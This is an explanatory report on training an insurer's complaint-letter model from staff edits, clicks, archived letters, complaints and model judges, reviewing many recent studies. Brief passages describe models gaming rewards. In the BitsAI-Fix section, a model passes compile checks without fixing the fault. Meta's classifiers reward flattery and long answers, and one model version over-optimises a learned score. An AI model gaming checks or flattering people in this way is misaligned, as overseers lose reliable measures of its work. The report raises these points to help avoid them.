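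The researchers tested the training on partly artificial data, in which GPT-5.5 edited drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits lowered one model's accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Nurse practitioners compared the trained and untrained models' summaries for ten hospital stays and found the untrained model's better supported by the patient's notes in eight. After the researchers removed unsupported changes from the edits, the trained model did as well as the untrained one or better in nine of the ten.

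Edits that reflected personal taste were harder to detect. GPT-5.5's labels of "general" or "personal" matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Removing the supposedly personal edits also reduced the improvement for two of the three models.

A change of wording can reflect an organisation's standards. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians about their edits. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Software could easily misclassify that edit as a habit of speech. Most edits concern content, however. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 713 edits from notes by 73 clinicians.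 Of these, 40.0% changed something about tests or procedures, 27.3% something about medication, 11.6% terminology and 7.2% style.

Which edits to discard also depends on whose preferences the model should learn. *DoubleAgents* (2025) includes a prompt for learning one user's email preferences, which tells the model to learn from changes to format and style and to ignore content such as specific dates. Applied to Mrs Hall's letter, it would keep the edit to the greeting and probably discard the deletion of the promise. That suits a personal assistant, but the insurer should keep the deletion and discard the greeting edit.

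The insurer could also ask handlers why they changed a draft. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes storing each correction with the exact changes, a short written reason and tags from a fixed list. The insurer's tags might be "breaks a rule", "wrong fact", "new information" and "my style". In an Airbnb pilot described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), support staff gave their reasons for adopting or rejecting a draft and flagged missing knowledge. Handlers who have to do this for every letter will soon choose tags carelessly, so asking about a sample is probably better.

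Removing unsupported facts can take out information the reader needs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewrote customer support replies to remove claims that the model could not have verified, then trained a model on the results. The trained model's replies matched the intended answer only 55.2% of the time, significantly less often than those of the GPT-5.5 model used for comparison. Some of the deleted claims may have been essential to the answer. Mrs Hall mainly wants to know when the assessor is coming, so adding the new date to the prompt is better than deleting it from the letter.

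### Where edits mislead

An unedited draft may be good, or the handler may have had no time to read it. In the data that Berger and colleagues used in 2024, 56.7% of the Russian drafts and 6.4% of the German ones were unedited. DPO doesn't use these drafts, but imitation trains on them and the cost method counts them as perfect. Handlers may also leave a warm letter alone because it looks finished, even though it makes a promise it shouldn't, and rewrite a cold but correct one. If they catch 40% of these promises and each correction has an edit cost of 0.4, a model that makes one in every letter has an average edit cost of 0.16. It therefore looks better than a model that writes cold, correct letters with an edit cost of 0.25 each. The insurer should have someone read a random sample of unedited letters before it treats them as approved.

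Staff may also abandon the draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 100 clinicians and 919 messages, clinicians started from a blank reply 42% of the time. When they used the draft, only 43% of their replies kept more than a tenth of its text. So fewer than a quarter of all the messages received a reply that resembled an edited draft. A complete rewrite can still serve as an example to imitate, but it makes a poor preference pair with the draft.

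When an employee corrects only some of a draft's faults, the edit is better used as a preference pair, with the edited version preferred to the original, than as an example to imitate. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in one study, and that omissions are especially hard to spot. A complaint handler might likewise delete an improper promise from a draft letter but not notice that the ombudsman's deadline is missing. The pair would correctly teach the model to avoid the promise, while training it to imitate the edited letter would also teach it to leave out the deadline.

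An edit that breaks a rule does more damage. If a kind handler adds "we will put your kitchen right" to a correct draft, the two versions in the resulting DPO pair differ only in the promise, and the forbidden one is marked as chosen. The insurer should check every edited letter against its firm rules before training, and reverse the pair if the handler introduced the breach.

Heavy editors can distort the data even when they follow the rules. If two of 40 handlers make half of all the edits, the model could learn to use their favourite greeting. The insurer can detect this by counting how many handlers make a change instead of how often it occurs, and it can limit the number of pairs it takes from each person. However, those two may be the only handlers who read the drafts carefully, so a manager should look at their edits before discarding any.

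Edits also become outdated when the organisation replaces its model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) examines about 24,000 human corrections of an older Amazon system's translations into Hindi. The corrected text was closer to the old system's wording than to the new model's in 55.3% of cases, and closer to the new model's in 23.7%. Some corrections kept formal words where the style guide required conversational ones. Training the new model to imitate the corrections raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no real difference.

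The researchers' own method makes both the old draft and its correction less likely, but lowers the draft's probability more. It also protects the new model's usual answer and limits the change at each token. This raised the pass rate by 14.9 points according to a model judge and by 13.8 according to professional translators, though accuracy fell somewhat. The trained model's translations were further from the old corrections than the untrained model's, so edit distance would have ranked the better model lower. The insurer should therefore calculate a model's edit costs only from corrections handlers made to that model's own drafts.

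## Ratings, acceptances and records of past work

Besides editing drafts, handlers signal their preferences when they click a thumbs-up, pick the better of two drafts, or ignore a draft and write their own letter. The insurer also has years of letters that staff wrote before it had a model. None of this needs extra labelling time, but nobody produced it as training data, so the insurer has to work out what each click or letter implies about its standard.

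### Turning signals into pairs and scores

| Signal | How it becomes training data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A score for one draft, or a pair if the same complaint has a liked and a disliked draft | The reason, and the opinion of everyone who didn't click |
| Choice between two drafts | A preference pair | Whether either draft was fit to send |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | A score, or a pair with the text the employee used instead | Whether the employee read it properly |
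| Follow-up complaint | The criticised draft as rejected, a better one as chosen | The better draft, which somebody has to write |
| Archived letter | An example to imitate, or the chosen letter in a pair with a model's draft | A rejected letter, and often the facts the writer knew |

A handler who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one draft, so there is no pair. Developers can instead train a classifier to predict the click. It gives each reply y a number u(x, y), and training minimises

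loss = −s log σ( u(x, y) ) − (1 − s) log( 1 − σ( u(x, y) ) )

where s is 1 if the reply got a thumbs-up and 0 if it didn't. σ(u) is then the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. It can serve as a reward, or developers can have the model write several replies to each prompt and train it to imitate the one with the highest score. The second use is known as rejection sampling.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users, cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often have extreme opinions. Suppose 10% of the insurer's drafts are bad, and handlers rate 20% of the bad drafts but only 2% of the good ones. More than half of the ratings will then be negative, even though 90% of the drafts are good. The loss above has a related flaw, because it treats a draft that a busy handler didn't rate like one rated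 bad.

### Choices made while grading

Staff can choose between two drafts as part of their normal work. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, tried this in a university probability course with about 300 students and more than ten teaching assistants each term. For each homework answer, a teaching assistant saw two draft comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. She could send either comment, edit one or write her own. If she sent a draft unchanged, it became the chosen output and the other draft became the rejected one. If she edited a draft or wrote her own comment, her text became the chosen output in two pairs, with a different draft as the rejected output in each. After each assignment, the researchers trained the small model with DPO on an average of 1,408 examples and used the new version for the next assignment.

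In a blind test, ten current or former course staff preferred the trained model's comments in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%. They also rated the trained model's comments more insightful than those of a version trained only to imitate past comments (3.13 versus 2.82 out of 5). GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows that a few thousand choices can make a small model fit one course better than a much larger general model.

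The figures from everyday grading are harder to interpret. Assistants chose the DPO-trained model's comments more often than GPT-4o's on all three assignments with usable data, by 27.5% to 13.8% on the last. But only one assistant graded each problem, and the problems changed with each assignment, so one person's taste could have affected the figures considerably. Assistants also wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of answers. Each of those comments produced two pairs, so a human comment must have been the chosen output in roughly two thirds or more of the pairs. The model therefore learned mostly from what the assistants wrote, and much less from their choices between drafts.

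The trained model suggested improvements less than the assistants did. When GPT-4o marked comments for this, the assistants' averaged 0.32 out of 1 and the model's 0.16. The model did better on positive tone. An insurer that trained a model on handlers' choices could similarly end up with friendlier letters that mention the ombudsman less often.

### Acceptance without a click

*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at ByteDance that repairs lint errors, the faults and style problems that automatic checks find in code. The tool suggests repairs on the page where developers review changes. At first the researchers counted clicks on an "Adopt" button, but they got very little data because most developers preferred to change the code in their own editor.

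The researchers then compared each suggestion with the code that the developer eventually submitted, and counted it as adopted only if the whole suggestion appeared there. This test is strict, because it counts a suggestion as rejected even if the developer only renamed one variable. It also counts a suggestion as adopted if the developer made the same repair without looking at it, although the match still shows that the suggestion was right. The insurer could compare drafts with outgoing letters in the same way, but it would need a looser test, because two good letters rarely match word for word.

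Before the tool had users, the researchers built about 16,000 training examples on which software could check whether the repaired code compiled and the warning disappeared. A model can learn to pass both checks without properly repairing the fault. So they added about 4,000 examples from real use, each with the developer's own repair as a reference. For these, leaving out small deductions for format, the reward was

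r = 0.3 + 0.7 · F if the code compiles, and 0 if it doesn't

where F measures the overlap with the developer's repair, from 0 to 1. A repair that compiles and has an overlap of 0.8 earns 0.86. Each superfluous change costs 0.1.

Li and colleagues first deployed a version of the model that had learned only from examples that software could check, then retrained it every week on user feedback. Senior engineers checked its repairs in live use and found that accuracy rose from 73.7% to 84.8% over the period of retraining. Li and colleagues credit the feedback, but they don't report a controlled comparison of training with and without the feedback examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them.

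### The signals Meta tried

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more, which is a very different aim from following a rule about promises, but the paper gives an unusually frank account of which user signals worked.

The researchers trained classifiers for five signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Only the thumbs-up and the continued conversation proved reliable enough to keep. Meta used them as extra scores in rejection sampling, and relied mainly on a reward model trained on comparisons by trained annotators. It kept the classifiers out of reinforcement learning for four reasons:

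- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions.
- Many clicked at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so flattery scored well.
- The proportion of positive to negative signals differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and image requests. A classifier could do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
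- The classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The insurer's handlers might likewise approve most drafts about simple claims, because those cases close quickly. A classifier trained on these approvals would then score letters higher for being about simple claims. Comparing only drafts for the same complaint removes much of this bias.

Version 12 showed the danger of optimising a model too far against any learned score. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed and the intensity of use fell by 2.9%. Meta has since tried to keep such win rates below 65%. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public did increase use.

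Labels that are good enough for training a model can be too noisy for testing it. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies from user conversations. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was right on 71.0% of the test pairs on which all three annotators agreed, practically the same as one trained only on unanimous pairs. Without training, the model was right on 66.8%. But when the test pairs also had one randomly chosen label each, the measured improvement was only about one point, from 59.0% to 60.2%. Clicks are probably noisier than these annotators' labels, so the insurer should test any model trained on clicks against its handlers' gold labels.

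Like edits, logs become less useful as the model changes. Meta trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. People used the copy trained on the latest prompts 10.6% more intensively.

### Old replies as preferred answers

An archive contains good answers but nothing to compare them with. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) used hotel managers' replies to TripAdvisor reviews as the chosen outputs and had GPT-4 write a deliberately worse version of each. Earlier research suggested that guests who complain about slow or rigid procedures respond best to explanations and redress, while those who complain about rudeness respond best to apologies and personal attention. For a complaint about a delay, GPT-4 therefore wrote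 a reply with more sympathy than explanation.

This gives the researchers some control over how the two replies differ, but a person wrote one and GPT-4 wrote the other, so they also differ in style throughout. A model could therefore learn a hotel manager's style without learning when to explain and when to apologise.

Some of the managers' replies in the archive dismissed complaints or insulted guests, so Wang and Ge first had a language model score the replies from 0 to 5 and removed those below 3. They kept 1,000 long replies to negative reviews and 200 replies to positive ones.

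Like employees who edit drafts, the managers knew things that the model couldn't, such as that a motel had been full that night. In a check of 40 negative reviews, a model trained on their replies made up an average of 5.8 facts per reply. Wang and Ge extracted the facts from the managers' replies and added them to the training prompts, which cut the average to 0.07. The insurer can do this more directly because it has the claim file.

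Three evaluators who had stayed in hotels preferred the trained model's replies to GPT-4's in 71.8% of comparisons on negative reviews, and GPT-4's in 7.2%. They also preferred the model's replies to the managers' own, which casts doubt on the assumption behind the training pairs that the manager's reply is the best one available. The evaluators judged as guests would, and couldn't know whether a hotel would have approved the redress that a reply offered.

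The greatest danger in the insurer's archive is that some letters follow rules that have since changed. Suppose the insurer banned promises two years ago. Many older letters will say "we will pay for your kitchen", and pairing one with a correct draft from the model would mark the letter with the promise as chosen. A general quality filter wouldn't catch this, since the old letters are often warm, detailed and helpful. The insurer needs to know when each rule came into force, discard or correct earlier letters, and check the rest against its current rules. It can also drop letters from cases in which the ombudsman later ruled against it. None of these filters will remove habits that nobody ever challenged, such as the discrimination in the German lender's records.

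### Learning from complaints

Users who don't click to give feedback may still write back to say what was wrong. *DRIFT* uses a set of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 had found user dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%.

The method uses the reply the user disliked as the rejected output. To produce the chosen output, it shows the model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and instructs it to write a better reply. After a round of DPO, the model writes new replies and the process repeats. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7.

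The researchers also tried the reverse, using replies that users had liked as the chosen outputs and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. The score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. They suspect the fixed set of liked replies had gone stale. The insurer would be using the same design if it always preferred archived letters to its model's drafts, so it should first check that the old letters are better.

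*DRIFT* does not check that the new reply is an improvement. Suppose the customer with the burst pipe answers reply B with "You don't even say whether you'll pay." The model may then write a letter that promises payment, and training would mark that letter as chosen. A customer can be right to feel dissatisfied with a letter that follows the insurer's rules. Her complaint is evidence about how the letter reads, so the insurer has to check any rewritten letter against its own rules before training on it. Complaints from handlers are safer, but handlers can also be satisfied with a letter that breaks a rule.

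An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found less value in such feedback. In two large collections of real conversations, the feedback helped explain when and why users were dissatisfied. But training on its content improved the model on short test questions written by people and not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench. According to *DRIFT*, the earlier study trained the model to imitate improved replies, whereas *DRIFT* also trained its model to avoid the disliked ones. That may explain why *DRIFT* made progress on WildBench, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

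Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, try to separate useful complaints from noise before training. Their method, UNO, works as follows:

1. A language model discards conversations without useful feedback and turns the rest into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its social impact, the rules are to use plain language and to emphasise real-world effects.
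2. The model rewrites its original reply to follow the rules, which gives a preference pair.
3. Software groups conversations with similar requests and rules.
4. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. The distance between the predicted and the actual rules, averaged over a group, is the group's "cognitive gap".
5. If the gap is small, the researchers train a small add-on to the model on the group's pairs and keep it only if it passes a test. If the gap is large or the add-on fails, they train a critic instead, which predicts what users would complain about so that the original model can revise its draft.

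The reasoning behind the gap is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let α be the share of feedback that is useful, and let P(small | useful) and P(small | noise) be the chances that useful feedback and noise have a small gap. Then

P(noise | small) = (1 − α) P(small | noise) / [ (1 − α) P(small | noise) + α P(small | useful) ]

If half the feedback is useful, and useful feedback is nine times as likely as noise to have a small gap, then 10% of the feedback with a small gap is noise. Feedback with a large gap could be noise or important information that the model lacks, and the researchers assume that the model can't distinguish the two.

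On a benchmark with simulated users, UNO beat simpler training on the same pairs. For tasks that required long answers to short requests, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 without training, about 70 after either imitation or ordinary DPO, and 77.1 with UNO. UNO also did best on real conversations, scored by an automatic reward model.

UNO's caution is a drawback for an organisation with its own rules. A general model wouldn't predict that the insurer forbids "we will put this right", so a handler's complaint about that phrase would have a large gap. UNO would therefore treat the insurer's most valuable feedback as probable noise. It would still use that feedback to train the critic, but the insurer can do better by asking a manager to read the rules from the groups with large gaps.

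### Estimating who pays attention

All these signals are reactions to text that a model wrote. If the model never mentions the ombudsman, no handler can approve a draft that does. Showing drafts from two different models widens the range, and Cai and Li use the same arrangement to estimate how carefully each user chooses. They assume that

P(user picks model 1's draft) = ½ + η ( p − ½ )

where p is the chance that a careful person would prefer model 1's draft for that prompt, and η, as in the model of crowdworkers' care, is the chance that the user judges carefully instead of picking at random. Over many prompts p averages out to μ, the share of comparisons that model 1 should win. Experts can estimate μ by labelling a few dozen pairs. Like Dawid-Skene, the method then alternates between estimating each user's η and updating its guess about how attentive users are in general. Developers train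 only on choices by users with a high η.

Suppose half the handlers are attentive and would pick model 1's draft in 80% of comparisons, while the other half guess. A handler who picks model 1's draft 16 times out of 20 has a 98% probability of being attentive, and one who picks it 12 times has a 16% probability. If attentive handlers would pick it only 60% of the time, they would average 12 out of 20, but a handler with that score would still have only a 60% probability of being attentive. The method therefore needs either many choices from each handler or a clear difference in quality between the models, and a clear difference means regularly showing staff worse drafts.

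Like Dawid-Skene, it can misjudge a careful person who disagrees with the others. A handler who notices promises that the people who estimated μ overlooked might choose model 1's draft only half the time, and so appear to choose at random. So would a handler who deals only with bereaved customers, if the two models do equally well on those cases. The insurer should have someone read a few of a person's choices before discarding them.

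### Conditions for using staff and customer data

A log of which handler accepted which draft, and when, is also a record of how individual employees work. In the European Union and Britain, data protection law covers such a log as long as the insurer can identify the people in it. The law still applies if the insurer replaces names with codes but keeps the key.

The insurer needs a lawful basis for using the log in training. Consent has to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board considers it problematic at work because employees may not feel able to refuse their employer. Employers more often rely on their legitimate interests, which they have to weigh against those of their staff. They must also tell staff what they collect and why, and employees have a right to object.

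Customers also have rights. A customer who describes her illness in a complaint gives the insurer that information so it can deal with her claim. The insurer has to justify using it to train a model separately, and needs additional grounds because the information is about health. Removing personal details before training reduces the risk. Meta checks conversations for identifying information before using them for annotation or training. Deleting a letter from a database is also much easier than deleting it from a model that has already learned from it, so the insurer should record which letters it used to train each version of the model.

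Wang and Ge recommend models with openly available weights partly because a company can run them on its own machines without sending customers' data to an outside provider.

Workplace law may add further conditions. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say in the introduction of technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance, so the insurer might need the council's agreement before logging clicks. An estimate of each handler's attentiveness is particularly sensitive because it amounts to a performance score. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

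Using the logs for appraisals would also spoil the data. Handlers will accept drafts they would otherwise have corrected if managers reward acceptances, or object to faults that don't matter if managers reward rejections. The insurer should keep individual figures away from line managers and commit to this in writing before logging begins.

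## Model judges that extend human labels

By now the insurer could have a guideline, a few hundred gold labels from its handlers and a few thousand pairs from their edits. A model judge can add far more labels by covering letters that no handler has time to read. These labels are useful only if they follow the insurer's standard rather than the judge model's general preferences. The insurer has to test for this, because labels that depart from the standard look as confident as those that follow it.

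### The procedure

The insurer works in a loop:

1. It writes its standard as principles, such as "make no promise before the assessor reports", or as a rubric.
2. In-house experts label a few hundred pairs, which the insurer splits into a working set and a final test set.
3. The judge labels the working set. It gets one question at a time and each pair in both orders, and it writes its reasons before its verdict.
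4. The insurer compares these labels with the experts', separately for each criterion, and someone reads the disagreements.
5. The insurer corrects the instructions, or the experts' label if the judge was right, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until agreement stops improving.
6. The judge labels the final test set once. If it does well enough, it labels the remaining pairs, and the experts keep checking a random sample.

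The test set has to stay separate from the working set because instructions revised ten times to fit the working set will also fit its quirks. It also has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of agreement. If the judge agrees with the experts on 180 of 200 test pairs, its true rate of agreement is probably between 85% and 93%.

The test set must also contain enough bad letters. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a paper on farming advice in Ghana, compared a judge's decisions with those of agricultural officers on 135 reports. The officers had accepted 116 reports and corrected 19, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 86% of the time without finding any faults. The insurer should therefore measure what share of forbidden promises its judge catches, as well as how often it agrees with the handlers overall.

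Judges can match experts closely when they have concrete points to check for. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a judge checked answers about public policy for key points taken from a reference answer. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in the field, and 94% were within one point of theirs on a scale with half-point steps.

An organisation can also tell a model to write one letter that follows the rules and one that breaks them, so that nobody has to judge the pair afterwards. However, the bad letters may break the rules too obviously. A model told to break the insurer's ban will probably write "we guarantee full payment", but the insurer most needs pairs about less obvious wording, such as "we will put this right".

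### Two early cases: IBM and the ABC

In 2024, two organisations described how they had turned their own documents into training data, using models much weaker than today's. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) uses IBM's business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 enforceable policies in 46 pages. In its design, "Framers" turn the document into training data, "Instructors" train the model, and "Auditors" test it.

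The Framers started with the questions, topics and call-out boxes already in the guidelines and had language models write 100,000 more examples. Filtering left about 76,000 for training. For a few policies, people also wrote short scenarios that complied with the policy, violated it or didn't give enough information to tell. In one compliant scenario, an employee declines to tell a friend about a confidential deal. Models could then write more scenarios for every policy.

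The researchers also proposed a map of the concepts in the guidelines. A rule that employees may not work for a competitor is of little use if the model has no information about who the competitors are. The map can also show whether every concept appears in the training data. An insurer could use both ideas. Its ban on promises depends on whether the assessor has reported, so its training data should include letters that nobody can judge without knowing this.

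Testers audited the training by giving the same prompts to a trained and an untrained model. If only the trained model handled a prompt well, the training was needed. If both failed, the model needed more or better data. If the untrained model did better, the training had made the model worse.

The paper demonstrates the method with three prompts. Asked how to combine a job at IBM with volunteering as an open-source developer, the untrained model warned about spending too much time volunteering, while the trained one referred to IBM's guidelines on open-source work. Achintalwar and colleagues give no measured results. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the demonstration didn't test the preference training in their design.

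In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024), Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM then tried preference training. They split the guidelines into 78 passages. A larger model picked out the passages that expressed a policy and wrote questions about them, each with one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. This produced about 164,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained Mistral-7B first on separate example answers and then on the pairs with DPO.

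A model judge compared the outputs of all the methods. The trained model won 60.3% of its comparisons after supervised fine-tuning and 61.5% after DPO, with margins of error of six to seven points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the win rate was 64.9% after fine-tuning and 64.0% after DPO. Training on preference pairs therefore gave no measurable improvement over fine-tuning on examples alone. Padhi and colleagues considered human studies infeasible, so nobody at IBM checked whether the model's answers followed company policy.

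*ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) created preference data based on the AI principles of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. GPT-4-turbo read a news article, wrote a question and answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the principles better (the chosen output) and again to go against them (the rejected output). The whole dataset had 897 samples.

The researchers tested the trained models on public benchmarks, using TruthfulQA as a proxy for the principle of accuracy and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, as a proxy for the principle of mitigating bias. Training on the ABC's data raised Llama-3-8B's TruthfulQA score 23.5% above its score before training. But training on 897 random samples from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised it by 21.8% and gave slightly better results on BBQ. For Mistral-7B, the ABC's data had a larger advantage on TruthfulQA (18.0%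 against 12.3%) but no advantage on BBQ. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the ABC's principles.

Those principles are also hard to turn into labels. The accuracy principle makes staff accountable for content made with AI, so it applies to the broadcaster rather than to a chatbot's answer. Seneque and colleagues left tests of the ABC's own standards to future work.

Their next paper, *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025), used the ABC's editorial policies, which are closer to a standard for outputs. It used no human preference data or separate reward model. Instead, part of the training signal came from how strongly the model's reasoning reflected the policy it had been given, compared with other policies. A model with a billion parameters gained 12.1 points on TruthfulQA and 6.9 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA gain is 51% in relative terms,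 which implies a final score of about 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These are again public benchmarks, which don't measure whether an ABC editor would accept the answers. Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters have since gone further by measuring their models or judges against labels from experts.

### Four judges on the same legal answers

If the insurer replaced its judge with another model, would it get the same training data? Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, examined this with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. (Their dataset is called LegalRewardBench, like the Chinese one that law students labelled, but the two are separate.)

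Four models answered each question from six different sets of legal passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer and three didn't, in which case the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the 2,400 responses in separate steps:

1. Did the model attempt an answer or abstain?
2. If it attempted one, did the passages support it?
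3. Was it correct?
4. Was it complete?

For the last two, the judge had an expert's reference answer. The researchers preferred the response that did better on the first question where the two differed, and discarded ties. If the passages didn't contain the answer, they compared responses on the first question only. This left 1,220 preference pairs.

Three other judges labelled the same responses. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from these labels, the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in only 1.2%. The rest presumably became ties. From these figures alone, a company might conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters.

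Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 depended only on whether a model had answered or abstained. The judges agreed on that for 99.9% of responses, and 99.8% of the 957 pairs kept the same preferred response. The other 263 pairs depended on the legal content, and by subtraction only about 164 of them (62%) did. The judges agreed least on whether the passages supported an answer, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.379. That kappa is low partly because 86% of answers got the same label, but the 62% suggests that the disagreement did affect the training data.

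Franzone and colleagues warn that agreement between judges doesn't replace checks by legal experts. The nine judges in Kohli's study provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and four judges with no information about the insurer's ban could all choose letter A.

A model can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled pairs. In the legal pairs, an abstention was typically about 11 tokens long and an attempted answer about 100, so a model could learn to choose by length. Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to make their lengths similar while keeping their faults. On a test with similar lengths, a model trained with DPO on the original legal pairs and some general ones chose correctly 66.0% of the time. After training on the rewritten pairs, it reached 84.9%. Some of the gain probably came from rewriting the training and test pairs in the same kind of way. The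 insurer should check its own data for similar patterns, such as cautious letters always being shorter.

### Where an average hides the failures

A judge can do well overall but fail on the cases that matter most. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels for how a model had handled a request matched one person's labels on 72 of 105 responses. They matched on 35 of the 38 responses that the person had labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". Some of these disagreements may be the person's mistakes, since there was only one human rater. Even so, an insurer's judge might have similar trouble, because a good letter about the burst pipe also helps the customer while withholding something. The automated labels came from the same model given three versions of the instructions,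 so agreement between the versions would have given little warning of the problem.

The choice of judge also changes how often a model appears to fail. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu and colleagues had four more judges re-mark 300 cases in which several company policies applied at once. Error rates varied by judge, but the ranking of the nine tested models stayed stable under two of the new judges and under the majority of all five. An insurer can therefore rely on a judge more for choosing between two versions of its model than for estimating what share of its letters break the rules.

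### What written rules leave out

Everything so far assumes that a judge with the insurer's rules in its prompt will apply them. Weller and Barkett tested something close to this when they showed models the weights behind past court rulings and credit decisions. Their prompts described each feature of a case as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. The score for how well a model's own weights then matched the organisation's was

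cos θ = ( β₁ · β₂ ) / ( |β₁| |β₂| )

where β₁ lists the organisation's weights and β₂ the model's. Suppose the insurer gives weights of 6, 3 and 1 to the ban on promises, a date for the next step and warmth, while a judge in effect gives them 1, 3 and 6. The top of the fraction is 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 and the bottom is 46, so the score is 0.46. Both would still prefer a letter that was better in every respect, which is why a test with easy pairs can miss the difference.

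In the court cases, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 once it had the weights, but only three of the ten models improved by a statistically significant amount. In the credit cases, scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.24, and none ended above 0.21.

The models took some account of the bank's policy. The average share of weight they gave to the state of an applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share for being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the bank had relied on that factor. The fall may reflect a refusal to discriminate, which would be welcome, but the models may also just have been bad at the task, since their decisions were right only 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a simple statistical model.

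The models' explanations were no better a guide to what they did. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the estimated weights showed that the models relied on such attributes less than the bank had. An insurer therefore can't safely conclude from a judge's written reasons that the judge gives priority to the ban on promises. The insurer can check by estimating the judge's weights from a few hundred labels, or by giving the judge pairs in which the warmer letter breaks the ban.

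Weller and Barkett gave the models a summary of past decisions instead of a rulebook, so their results don't directly measure how well a model follows written rules. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They used chatbot replies to online shoppers that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They gave small judge models either a short rubric or the full guideline that the human raters had used.

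The full guideline greatly improved agreement on toxicity. For Llama 3.1 8B, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.539 to 0.644, partly because the model had previously reversed the scale. For bias and personalisation, the guideline improved agreement for some judges and reduced it for others.

The researchers then trained the judges on 9,615 rated replies with a method called soft prompt tuning. It puts a sequence of vectors in front of the text:

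p₁, …, p₃₂, e₁, …, eₙ

The vectors e₁ to eₙ represent the words of the rubric and the reply. Training changes only the vectors p₁ to p₃₂, not the model itself, to make the human rating the model's most likely next output. These trained vectors work like an instruction that nobody had to write. Every judge agreed with people better with the trained vectors and the short rubric than with the full guideline, at least when training began from the better of two starting points. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.752 over three runs. Qwen 3.5 9B did as well with the trained vectors alone as with the vectors and a rubric.

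The ratings evidently contained information that the guideline didn't, such as where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4. They covered general qualities rather than one company's private rules, but an unwritten house style would presumably be even harder to learn from a document. Written rules alone therefore seem adequate for labelling explicit matters, such as whether a letter gives a date. To label a phrase such as "we will put this right", the judge also needs examples of the insurer's past rulings. Few companies have 9,615 ratings from their own experts, so most will have to put a few well-chosen examples in the judge's prompt.

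### Spending human labels where they help most

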